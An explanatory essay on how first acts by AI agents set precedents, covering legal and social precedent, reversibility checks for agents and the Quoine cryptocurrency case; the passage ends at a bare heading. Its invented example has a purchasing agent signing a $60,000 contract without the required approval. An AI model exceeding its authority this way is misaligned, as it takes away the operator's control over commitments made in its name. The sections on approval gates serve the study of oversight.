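# How the First Actions Taken by AI Systems Set Precedents and Expectations

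## What it means for a first act to set a precedent

A precedent is a past act or decision that later people treat as a reason to act or decide the same way. The idea is most closely associated with law, where courts follow earlier rulings, but it also applies wherever people have to treat each other consistently. A manager, for example, may refuse a reasonable request for fear that granting it would bring many more. AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as produce text, now buy goods, send offers and file documents for the companies that run them. Some of these acts are first instances, the first publicly known acts of their kind by an AI system. Courts, regulators and trading partners can continue to expect similar acts even after someone reverses the first one.

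In an invented example, a garden furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy materials. The agent may ask for quotes, but the purchasing manager must sign off on each order before it goes out. One Monday, the agent signs a $60,000 contract without sign-off for 40,000 steel brackets, to be delivered in three months. On Tuesday, the manager finds the contract and calls the supplier to cancel. The supplier has not yet bought any steel and agrees without charging a fee.

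By Tuesday evening most things are back where they were on Sunday. The order has gone from both companies' books, no money has moved, and the supplier's production slot is free again. A reversibility check, which classifies an agent's action by whether anyone can restore the files, money, access or objects it changes, would find little to worry about here. But several things have not gone back:

- The supplier's sales staff now believe that this customer's agent can place orders. They also believe that the customer will ask to be let off when it dislikes one.
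- The furniture company's lawyers had never considered whether such a contract binds the company. They have now written a memo that gives an answer, and the next lawyer to face the question will start from the memo.
- The supplier mentioned the episode at an industry meeting, and an official at a trade regulator opened a file on purchases by AI agents.
- Two competitors heard the same story. One now lets its own agents sign orders below $50,000, on the theory that mistakes are cheap to cancel. The other had planned to buy a purchasing agent and has put the plan off.

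Cancelling the contract did not undo what people had learned from it. If anything, it taught them more, because the free cancellation was also a first instance. The competitor with the $50,000 limit drew its lesson from the cancellation, and might have drawn the opposite one if the supplier had insisted on payment.

### Four routes from one act to later ones

Legal precedent is the most formal way for one act to shape another, and the bracket contract is much less formal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* defines a precedent in the strict sense as a court's decision on a disputed point of law. Such a decision has practical authority, which means later courts must follow it because the earlier court made it. By contrast, a decision with only theoretical authority is good evidence of what the law is, and a later judge who finds better evidence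 can drop it. Edmundson's *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court* (2008) explains that a judge who follows precedent does so regardless of how persuasive the earlier reasoning would have been on its own.

A precedent of this kind binds only lower courts and the court that set it. Federal trial judges in the United States must follow the appeals court for their circuit, and most appeals courts follow their own past rulings unless they have strong grounds to overrule them. For other courts, a ruling is persuasive authority, which they may follow but need not. *PriCL* (2015), a framework for reasoning about privacy cases, gives the example of a court that adopts a lower court's argument because it finds it convincing. Judges in Germany and France often follow earlier decisions even though they have no duty to.

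Most lawsuits set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and argue about what happened. Suppose the supplier had refused to cancel the contract and had sued. If the two companies disagreed about whether the supplier had been warned that the furniture company's agent could not sign, the judge would decide whom to believe, and the ruling would not help with later cases. It would help only if both sides agreed on the facts and disagreed about whether such a contract binds the company.

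There is some dispute about how much legal precedent constrains courts even then. Most empirical studies find that the US Supreme Court's earlier rulings rarely constrain it, according to the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, an essay for a 2018 symposium. *Precedent as Permission*, an article in the Texas Law Review, takes up Justice Clarence Thomas's suggestion that precedent allows a court to keep an earlier reading of the law but doesn't oblige it to. By contrast, Capps (2026) argues in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* that a judge who respects a precedent must also update her other beliefs as if its holding were true, so the ruling bears on cases it doesn't directly cover. A ruling that the bracket contract binds the company would then carry some weight in a dispute over an agent that accepted a settlement offer, even though that dispute involved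 no brackets or purchase orders. The permissive reading may matter most for a first instance, because it gives a judge who has no idea what to do about an AI agent's contract a ruling she can cite, even if she isn't required to.

A convention is a pattern people follow because they expect others to follow it, so it doesn't need a court. The standard account is Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which credits the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination games. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many picked the information desk at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. No place or hour was better in itself, so people chose what stood out because they expected the other person to choose it too.

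A solution can stand out because people have used it before. Lewis's example, which Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* works through, comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls were once cut off without warning after three minutes. The two people would stay disconnected if both waited, or if both rang back and got a busy signal. It would work for either one to ring back while the other waited, and in Oberlin the original caller rang back.

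A simple calculation shows why a single occasion can matter so much here. Suppose a restored call is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and ignore the effort of dialling. If I think you will wait with probability *p*, ringing is worth *p* to me and waiting is worth 1 − *p*, so I should ring whenever *p* is above one half. With no reason to prefer either rule, *p* starts at one half. Remembering one call on which the caller rang back is enough to move *p* away from one half, and if you remember the same call, your guess about me shifts to match. The next call then becomes a second example. A single past case has much less effect where people have strong independent reasons to do one thing or the other.

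The furniture company and its supplier face the same kind of problem. One of them should check that the agent had approval. If both check, they waste effort, and if neither does, bad orders go through. In the example, the supplier didn't check and the buyer did, a day late. Both sides may now expect that division of labour, and it could persist even if a check by the supplier would have worked better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* explains that once people have reached an equilibrium, each prefers that it continue over any one person breaking it, even those who would rather be in a different equilibrium. *Convention for One* (2026) extends Lewis's account to a single person coordinating with past and future selves. By analogy, the purchasing department could, on its own, fall into a habit of letting the agent sign and cancelling in the morning.

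A descriptive norm is a belief about what others commonly do, as distinct from what they approve of. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls beliefs about the first empirical expectations and beliefs about the second normative expectations. On her account, a descriptive norm needs only empirical expectations, so people follow it if they believe enough others do. The competitor that set the $50,000 limit took the story as information about how firms in its trade were using agents, and had no need to coordinate with the furniture company. One firm is very thin evidence of what is common, as the competitor would have recognized if asked, but it had no other case to compare, as is usual with a first instance.

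Disapproval does not reliably stop a first act from setting a precedent. When a trade magazine criticizes the furniture company, every reader also learns that a furniture company's agent signs contracts. Those readers may include other software. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) discuss social norms that emerge among AI agents. They argue that such effects have to be assessed across the whole system, because behaviour that is harmless in one component can do harm in the aggregate. This reasoning applies to a single cancelled order, which does almost no harm by itself.

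Reliance is simpler and means that someone plans around what was done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that private individuals do not normally regard a past decision as committing them to repeat it, except when someone else has relied on what they did or come to expect it again. Companies rely on legal rulings in the same way. Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) describes a firm that needs to know which transactions the law permits before it commits money, and cites Justice Louis Brandeis's view that in most matters settling a question is more important than getting it right.

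Reliance can also prevent an act from being undone. In the encyclopedia's running example, a person receives trust property as a gift from a trustee who had no right to give it away. She must return it, but if she has since used it as security for a loan, a later court may let her keep it because she changed her position to her detriment. Similarly, Tuesday's telephone call would have gone differently if the supplier had bought steel on Monday afternoon.

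### How far a precedent reaches

This still leaves open what the bracket contract is a precedent *for*. Schauer's 1987 article "Precedent" raised this problem and asked lawyers to look forward as well as back: "Today is not only yesterday's tomorrow; it is also tomorrow's yesterday" (quoted in Waldron, *Stare decisis and the rule of law*). Looking forward is hard because people in the future will choose the description under which a new case counts as the same as today's.

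Schauer's later book illustrates this with two cases. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a New York court held a car maker liable to a buyer for a defective wheel, although the buyer had no contract with the maker. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a woman in Paisley found the remains of a snail in her ginger beer and sued the bottler. Schauer asks whether *MacPherson* would have covered the snail case if it had arisen in New York. Both cases involved a consumer purchase with a hidden defect that hurt someone, but a car is expensive and dangerous, and ginger beer is neither. He answers that the facts alone do not settle whether the cases are alike. An airport inspector treats vodka and water alike because both are liquids, while an official enforcing the drinking age does not. In the 2018 essay he makes the stronger claim that the later decider ascribes likeness to cases rather than finding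 it in them.

The bracket contract will bear at least two descriptions.

One way to describe the act is that a company's purchasing system sent an order and the supplier accepted it. Firms have used software to reorder stock for decades, so on this description the agent is nothing new. The resulting rule is that a company is responsible for the orders its systems send. Under that rule, suppliers don't have to ask who approved an order, and Tuesday's cancellation was a favour.

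*An agent with limited powers went beyond them.* The closest analogy is an employee who signs something he had no right to sign. Under the resulting rule, the supplier bears the risk unless the company's own conduct suggested that the agent had the power, which lawyers call apparent authority. On this view, there may never have been a contract, and the cancellation only corrected the records.

The facts are the same under both descriptions. Even whether the contract was a first instance depends on which one is chosen, since under the purchasing-system description it comes after millions of automated orders. There are other descriptions too. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI agent with no identifiable owner to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a judgment when the owner is out of reach. The paper treats legal personhood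 as a bundle of rights and duties that communities confer to solve practical problems. If that is right, inspecting the agent will not show which description is correct.

Later deciders are not completely free to choose what a precedent means. A court that wants to avoid a binding precedent can distinguish it by pointing to a new fact and making a narrower ruling, but the new ruling must keep the factors the old one relied on and still support the old result. The first court can also narrow the choices. *Crafting Precedent* advises judges that although a future court will decide what their opinion means, they can make its job easier by stating their reasoning and its limits. The furniture company had the same opportunity on Tuesday. Telling a supplier "our agent had no authority to sign" would suggest one rule, while "we no longer need the brackets" would suggest the other.

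Lewis met the same difficulty outside the law, in a passage that *The Ambiguity of Precedent* (2012) quotes. Suppose I telephoned you yesterday, we were cut off, and I rang back. Today you telephoned me and we were cut off again. I could follow yesterday's precedent either by ringing back, as I did then, or by waiting for you to ring, since you are the original caller this time. Lewis thought precedents work in practice because people mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the rest. This is a fair answer to the worry that a precedent could mean anything, and it explains why nobody in Oberlin was confused for long. It helps less with AI agents, because people have had little time to learn which analogies others will notice, and it is probably weakest for a first instance.

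### Causing a norm, revealing one, drawing attention

People can easily overestimate the effect of a first act. Suppose that after the bracket episode a dozen suppliers accept orders from AI agents without asking about sign-off. The episode may have caused this, if the suppliers had no settled practice, heard the story and copied it. Or the suppliers may have been doing it quietly for a year, in which case the episode revealed an existing norm. A third possibility is that no supplier changed anything, and journalists started asking about a practice they had ignored.

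These differ in what the suppliers would have done had the agent never signed. Nobody can observe that directly, but dated records help. Order logs from before the Monday in question would show whether suppliers were already accepting such orders, and a supplier that never heard the story makes a useful comparison. A later decision that cites the episode is weaker evidence than it looks. The Legal Realists, a school of mostly American lawyers whom Schauer discusses in the 2018 essay, held that judges commonly reach a result on other grounds and then look for a past case that supports it. A purchasing director who says "everyone does this now, look at the furniture people" may also have decided on other grounds before citing the example.

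The categories also overlap. If each supplier accepted agents' orders while believing it was the only one doing so, the publicity would have revealed an existing practice. It would also have created a new expectation by letting suppliers know about each other. That counts as a cause, though a smaller one than the headlines would suggest.

### Four questions to ask of a case

Any actual case of a first act by an AI system can be put to the same four questions:

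1. What did someone undo, and how completely?
2. What persisted afterwards?
3. By which route did it persist: legal precedent, convention, descriptive norm or reliance?
4. Could a person reviewing the plan beforehand have foreseen it?

The manager and the supplier undid the whole bracket transaction, but a belief, a memo, a file and two changed plans remained. No court ruled, so there is no legal precedent, although the lawyers' memo will probably have some of the same effect inside the company. The supplier's belief could become a convention about who checks. The competitor with the $50,000 limit acted on a descriptive norm, and if it now cuts the staff who used to approve small orders, it will also be relying on that norm.

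It is harder to judge how much a reviewer could have foreseen. On Monday morning, she could have predicted that the supplier would draw some conclusion about the agent's powers and that the lawyers would have to answer a new question. She could have guessed that other firms would hear about what happened. She could hardly have known that one competitor would loosen its rules and the other would become more cautious.

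## What reversibility checks for AI agents record and leave out

An AI agent that can place orders and send messages will sometimes do things its operator wants to undo. Developers have started to build reversibility checks for such agents, and regulators have taken up the idea. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, lists the reversibility of an agent's actions as a risk factor in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), along with the range of actions the agent can take and its level of autonomy.

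Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that carry information from one task to the next, and found that only 27 offered any way to roll a change back. They add that payments and sent messages often cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own what it changed. A supplier's belief about what a customer's agent can do is even harder to reverse, and it is not clear that any current check would record it.

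### The five Reversibility Classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five Reversibility Classes. A tool call is a request that an agent sends to outside software, such as "delete this file" or "send this email". The classes describe what happens if the call works as intended, so they do not cover malfunctions. The examples in the last column are invented and use the furniture company with the cancelled bracket contract.

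| Class | Criterion | Suggested permission | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking | Reading a price list |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the operator can write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing a private draft order after saving the old draft |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Reserving a van that costs $50 to release |
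| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials, availability and physical objects also belong here | Ask every time | Giving a new user access to the ordering system |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously | Emailing a supplier next year's chair designs |

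An agent cannot take an R4 action alone, but a person can authorise it. A call with several effects gets the highest class that applies to any of them, and an unclassified tool gets R4. The released software has simpler defaults than the table. It requests approval for R2 to R4 and leaves the operator's existing permissions in force for R0 and R1.

Exact restoration, which R1 requires, depends on three conditions. The earlier state must be fully recorded. The person or company whose authority the agent is using must already be able to restore that state without help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change might meet the first condition but not the other two.

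The condition about outsiders is the important one for precedent. The bracket contract fails it because the supplier received the order on Monday. Under this definition, Tuesday's cancellation did not exactly restore the earlier state, even though both companies' order books looked as they had on Sunday. The definition gives a better answer here than comparing the books would.

The condition is harder to apply than to state, because so many changes reach outsiders by accident. Waghmare and Sufi handle this with a convention. If the agent delivers content to outsiders on purpose, the call is R4, even if someone can delete the stored message afterwards. If the agent changes something and a notification goes out as a by-product, the class depends only on how recoverable the change itself is. The bracket contract could therefore get any of three classes:

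- R4, if signing means that the agent sends the supplier a signed document.
- R3, if the agent makes an entry in a purchasing portal, the portal notifies the supplier, and cancelling depends on the supplier's agreement.
- R2, if the agent uses the same portal and the terms let the customer cancel for a fixed fee. A pre-approved budget could then cover the order without anyone looking at it.

The supplier learns nearly the same thing in all three cases. It learns as much from an automatic notice that the customer's purchasing agent has placed an order as from a signed document, and probably more if the notice names the agent. The convention is a sensible way to decide whether someone can restore a record, but a poor way to predict whether anyone will draw a conclusion from the act.

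### Why the registry and its reviewer disagreed

Waghmare and Sufi also published a registry that assigns draft classes to 536 tools from 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside software. The registry puts 333 of the tools in R0, 115 in R4, and the other 88 in the three classes between them.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools with AI assistance. He rated 148 and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of his ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. This is weak evidence about accuracy because the only reviewer was a co-author, and for 139 of the ratings he approved an AI system's proposals in batches.

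The pattern of disagreements is more informative than the match rate. The reviewer mostly agreed with the registry about which calls change nothing and which can't be undone, but he rejected nearly every claim that the original state could be restored exactly. Among the sampled tools, 28 of the 34 in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4 kept their class. R1 is the class for exact restoration, and only one of its 31 tools stayed there. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Another 20 tools moved from R3 to R4.

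Some of the ratings differ because raters disagree about how to count effects that outsiders can see. Suppose an agent moves a delivery date in a shared calendar, and the calendar emails the supplier. The agent can move the date back, but the supplier has already read the email. Under the registry's convention, the email is incidental and the call may be R1, while a reviewer who counts every possible notification will rate it higher. Raters also made different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether to include possible failures. Some differences were mistakes, such as an AI suggestion of R0 for a browser search tool that can also write its output to a file. Waghmare and Sufi left the ratings unchanged and acknowledge that raters need clearer guidance on distinguishing intended disclosure from incidental notification.

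I doubt clearer guidance would settle questions about precedent, because two reviewers could agree on who will receive a notification and still have no view on how the recipients will interpret it.

### Where an observer's expectation would go

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) starts from a different problem: what an agent should do when its user changes the instructions halfway through a task. The paper divides the agent's situation into two parts. The epistemic state is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, which the operator can always roll back by cutting the context off at an earlier point. The world state is whatever the agent has changed in its environment, and the operator can roll back only some of those changes.

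The supplier's expectation belongs to the world state because it is the supplier's belief, not the agent's. Deleting the agent's memory of Monday does not erase the supplier's. The scheme has room for this expectation, since the world state covers any change the agent causes to the environment, but Zhai and colleagues describe that state in terms of files, bookings, messages and payments.

One scheme sorts actions into four groups. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as deleting a file the agent has just created. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can produce an acceptable result. Irreversible actions cannot be compensated for, or compensation costs too much. A sent email counts as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Under the Reversibility Classes, the same email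 is R4 if it goes to an outsider.

The two schemes differ because they use different tests of success. Zhai and colleagues accept a compensation if the resulting state satisfies the user's new instructions, regardless of the recipient's opinion. In one of their test scenarios, an agent planning an event has already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user switches to an outdoor barbecue. Their algorithm finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new plan, compensates from that action onward, and keeps the work before it. Across 144 runs per method with the DeepSeek-V3 model, the algorithm scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, while starting from scratch scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41.

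These results are good for the problem studied, but the tools were simulated and no guest received the proposal. The judge, another language model, inspected the text of the emails, the bookings and the payments. The score would have been the same even if the corrections had taught guests to ignore the first message from this planner.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) use a stricter gate in *POLAR*. Their system represents the world as database entries, each with a type, an identifier and a value, and searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the proposed action. Each step gets a reversibility score between 0 and 1, and the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The gate blocks any action whose sequence scores below 0.80. The database has no entries for people's expectations, but any action with an external side effect automatically scores 0, so the gate does block many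 acts that outsiders would notice.

This is a crude substitute. In a simulated shop, the actions the gate blocked most often included customers' returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which can be legitimate requests. With one model, gpt-oss-120B, the average task reward in the shop fell from 0.455 without the gate to 0.213 with it, and Kang and colleagues offer the blocked actions as a plausible explanation. Returns are also routine, so handling one more doesn't change anyone's expectations. A gate that blocks both a routine return and a first-of-its-kind contract does not identify which acts set precedents.

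Other designs allow private changes but hold back visible ones. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an agent makes recoverable local changes in a provisional copy, while messages and other outward effects wait until the system has validated the whole task. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot before an agent overwrites a file or changes a database. It notes that a snapshot cannot guarantee that a sent email or published message can be reversed, and calls for human approval of irreversible external actions.

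### What the checks get right, and what a label omits

These checks rightly treat disclosure as a serious effect, and this can prevent a precedent even if precedent isn't among their criteria. If the furniture company had run a check that classed its order as R4, the agent would have had to stop on Monday, and the manager would have seen the contract before the supplier did. The supplier would not have formed its belief, and the events that followed from it would not have happened.

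There is also some evidence that checking for disclosure catches acts that simpler rules miss. Waghmare and Sufi applied several policies to 2,158 recorded agent runs, in 29 of which they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that requests approval for writes but not for reads would have flagged 18 of the 29. A guard that treats an outgoing call as R4 once the agent has read data flagged all 29, with only nine extra approval requests over 1,209 ordinary runs. All 11 additional catches depend on counting a web page request as a possible leak, and replaying recorded runs cannot show what the agents would have done after a refusal.

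When the request reaches a manager, the R4 label shows her that the supplier will see the order and can't be made to forget it. It doesn't show whether the supplier will conclude that the agent may sign contracts, that cancelling is free, or nothing at all. She has to work that out herself, and the label gives her no particular reason to try.

The class depends on the tool, the arguments and, for some rules, what the agent has already done in that session, not on whether anyone has taken the action before. The first contract that an AI agent ever signs gets the same class as the ten-thousandth if both go through the same tool in the same way, though the first may shape expectations much more. The guard produced 1,904 approval requests in those 1,209 ordinary runs, or about three for every two runs. A manager working through that many requests could easily approve a first instance along with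 routine emails.

The checks also miss most expectations formed inside the company. The third condition for exact restoration concerns outside parties, so an agent that changes a private internal record can satisfy it even if the whole purchasing department sees the change. If the department makes a habit of correcting the agent afterwards, each correction may qualify as R1, and the checks will not record the habit.

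One of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. An agent created a database table, someone else added a row to it, and the experimenters then reversed the agent's action by dropping the table. The database matched its original state exactly, but the other person's row was gone. They conclude that a recovery test should also check whether later legitimate work has survived. In the bracket case, later work such as the lawyers' memo did survive the cancellation, but a comparison of order books would also miss it. Such checks can be very exact about the state they do cover. When the experimenters created a table with automatic numbering and then dropped it, an empty internal table remained, and they treated that as a real difference.

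### Relative reachability and the supply contract

Researchers worked on a mathematical version of this problem before agents built on language models were common. They wanted reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, to avoid needless damage that the reward did not penalise. One approach subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent makes other situations harder to reach.

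Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed such a penalty. Earlier measures only considered whether the agent could still get back to a reference state. An agent that broke one vase then received the same penalty as an agent that broke a hundred. Relative reachability instead takes every possible state, measures how much less reachable it is than it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and averages the losses:

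```
d(s, s') = (1/|S|) × Σ_x max( R(s', x) − R(s, x), 0 )
```

Here *s* is the current state, *s'* is the baseline state that inaction would have produced, and |*S*| is the number of possible states. *R*(*s*, *x*) is the reachability of state *x* from *s* and ranges from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability of ever getting from *s* to *x*. Taking the maximum with 0 means that gains in reachability do not offset losses.

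A first model of the bracket contract has only two states, "signed" and "not signed". After the cancellation, the company is in "not signed", as it would have been had it done nothing. Both states are as reachable as before, so the penalty is 0.

Next, let the state include the supplier's expectation that the agent can place orders. There are three possible states, and "nothing signed, no expectation" is the baseline:

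| State | Reachability under inaction | Reachability after cancellation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing signed, no expectation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed, with expectation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cancelled, expectation remaining | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average loss is 1/3, assuming that the company could sign again after cancelling and that the supplier never forgets. The facts of the case are the same in both models, and the penalty rises from 0 to 1/3 only because the second model can represent the expectation.

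Krakovna and colleagues preferred a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. They did so because simulated agents that they had rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt sometimes put it back afterwards, since the vase would have broken if the agents had never acted. With the stepwise baseline, the three-state model applies the whole 1/3 penalty when the agent signs and none when the manager cancels. That timing suits a reviewer, who can still act on the contract on Monday morning.

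### Why an "expectation" variable is hard to add in practice

Adding the variable took one line in the table. Everything difficult is in the assumptions behind that line.

The penalty depends on how finely the model describes expectations. Suppose the model distinguishes a supplier who has learned only that the agent signs contracts from one who has also learned that this customer asks to cancel them. There are now four states: the untouched state, a contract signed before the supplier learns about cancelling, the cancelled contract, and a new contract signed afterwards. After cancelling, the company can no longer reach the first two of these four states, so the penalty rises to 1/2. The formula doesn't determine whether the model should have three states or four.

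The penalty also depends on whether people forget. In the three-state example, the expectation might have a chance *q* of disappearing each day, perhaps because the sales staff who remember the episode change jobs. If reachability means only that a state can eventually be reached, the penalty drops to 0 however slow the forgetting is. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a discounted version, in which each step of delay multiplies reachability by 0.99. With one step a day, the reachability of the untouched state after the cancellation is 0.99*q* / (1 − 0.99(1 − *q*)). A daily chance of 1 in 30 gives a penalty of about 0.08, and a chance of 1 in 365 gives about 0.26. The company has no obvious way to find out which of these chances is closer to the real one.

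A reversibility check would also need an estimate of what would have happened without the agent's action. If another customer's agent would have signed a contract with the same supplier on Wednesday, the supplier would have formed the same expectation anyway, so the penalty measured on Thursday against complete inaction is 0. Inaction can also create expectations. A supplier used to an order every Monday will draw some conclusion if none arrives. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes the related safety point that inaction is a bad baseline for a car already on a highway, because it would probably lead to a crash.

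Lindner and colleagues raise another difficulty that seems to me worse for expectations than for vases. These penalties measure how much has changed and need separate information about whether the change was bad. In their example, an agent running a chemical plant is penalised for the total mass of waste, so it prefers a small amount of toxic waste to a larger amount of harmless waste. Expectations can be valuable as well as harmful. Both sides may want a supplier to learn that a company honours its agent's orders, but relative reachability would penalise this as heavily as the supplier learning that the company backs out. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, possibly learned from human feedback, but someone would still have to decide which expectations are good.

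The other difficulty is that these checks can penalize ordinary actions. When almost anything an agent does changes the world in some lasting way, a strong penalty discourages it from acting at all, and a weak one allows real damage. Expectations raise the same problem, because anyone who watches an agent act learns at least a little from it. A variable that tracked expectations in that much detail would register a loss for every email the agent sends.

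Even with good answers to all of this, the calculation would be too large. The exact formula compares reachability between all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not tractable beyond gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares). They propose using a representative set of states instead. To apply this to expectations, somebody would have to choose that set, and the two competitors' opposite reactions to the bracket story suggest that it would be easy to choose badly.

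In a precedent review, a reviewer judges before an act which later acts it would make easier, harder or expected. The judgement can be rough and put in words rather than numbers. But the reviewer needs some basis for predicting what observers will infer from the act, and the best one available is what people have inferred from earlier acts.

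## Cancelled cryptocurrency trades and a chatbot's refund promise

In April 2017, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore found that software had made wildly mispriced trades overnight, and it cancelled them the next day. The firm that had profited from the trades did not agree to the cancellation and sued. Two courts held that the exchange had breached its contract, and lawyers still consult the appeal ruling on what happens when a program makes a contract by mistake. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in Canada ordered an airline to pay about C$812 over a wrong answer from its chatbot. No court has to follow that decision, but it has become a standard example of a company being held responsible for its AI.

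### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The exchange, Quoine, ran a platform where users swapped currencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the platform's main market maker, meaning it kept buy and sell orders on offer so that other users could trade. The program that placed these orders took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which lost its price feed and stopped placing orders. An alert that should have warned the staff was switched off.

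Over the next six days, the remaining orders dwindled. By 19 April there were so few that the platform wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which came from B2C2, an English trading firm. B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the software, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether to keep it running if it found no usable orders.

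B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it should have received about 12. The trial judge counted seven trades and the majority on appeal counted thirteen, but the total was the same. The two buyers did not have most of the bitcoin in their accounts. One of them, a firm called Pulsar, had supposedly spent 3,000 bitcoin but had only about 13.5.

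At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine's chief technology officer cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments. This restored everything on Quoine's own books. But on nine other exchanges, B2C2's software had already made sales equal to just under a third of the bitcoin.

The bigger obstacle was Quoine's terms of use, under which a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement posted on its website a month earlier, which warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Simon Thorley, the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court, held that the statement had not changed the contract because Quoine never told users that it contained a new term. He found Quoine in breach of both contract and trust. In *Quoine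 Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal overturned the finding on trust and upheld the one on contract by four to one. Thorley did not order Quoine to return the bitcoin, because its price had risen so far that he thought such an order would be too harsh. He left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

A reversibility check would have been reassuring about the cancellation, because Quoine could restore the account balances and did. But comparing the balances before and after could not have shown whether Quoine was entitled to cancel the trades.

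### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a narrow exception to the law's usual practice of holding people to bad bargains. It applies when one side is mistaken and the other side knows it. In an earlier Singapore case, a website offered printers at an obviously wrong price. One buyer saw that the offer was too good to be true and told his friends, who also bought printers. The seller did not have to honour the sales.

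Singapore law has two versions of the doctrine:

- At common law, the other side must actually have known about the mistake, and the mistake must concern a term of the contract. The contract is then void, as if it had never existed.
- In equity, a more flexible body of rules, it is enough that the other side ought to have known, provided that it also acted unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, which means that it stands until someone has it set aside. A court can refuse to do that if it would hurt a third party who has since bought the goods.

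Both versions depend on what somebody knew when the contract was made, so they are hard to apply if two programs made it around midnight and no human at either firm knew about it.

Quoine asked the judges to imagine that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange. It argued that B2C2 would then have realised at once that nobody meant to pay 250 times the market rate. The majority rejected this as artificial because the parties had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

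The majority instead worked back from the trades to what the programmer knew, because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Such a program can only do what its programmer set it up to do. Thorley had reached the same view at trial, where he compared trading programs to kitchen blenders.

The two courts differed slightly about timing. Thorley considered the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the relevant code. The majority extended the period to the moment of the contract and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Otherwise, someone could learn of a counterparty's mistake, leave the software running to exploit it, and escape the rule. The majority's test was whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of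 that.

Boonen passed this test easily. He had twice lowered the fallback price, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. He mainly wanted to keep his software running and protect the firm if something strange happened. He knew that the order book might empty one day, but had not thought in detail about how. The courts accepted that his choice of price was opportunistic but not sinister. His email the next morning did not count against him because he sent it after the trades, and the majority thought he sounded surprised in it.

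The majority quoted a criticism of the trial ruling by two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, who objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. If so, a firm that traded by algorithm would be immune from the doctrine. The majority replied that the programmer only has to foresee the type of mistake, not the particular one. This answers the objection for a programmer who sets a trap, but less well for one who gives little thought to how an absurd trade might come about. The rule may even favour him, because the less he considers the possibility, the less he knows. Equity limits this advantage by counting what he ought to have known, but it also requires the other side to prove unconscionable conduct.

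The rule may also bind Singapore's lower courts only in part. The majority decided that the two customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, much like a buyer in an 1871 English case who bought new oats believing they were old. Because this was not a mistake about a term of the contract, the argument failed at common law. The majority went on to consider the programmer's knowledge because they had left open whether equity might cover a wider range of mistakes. A later judge who disliked the programmer rule could therefore argue that its common law part was unnecessary to the result.

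### Lord Mance's dissent

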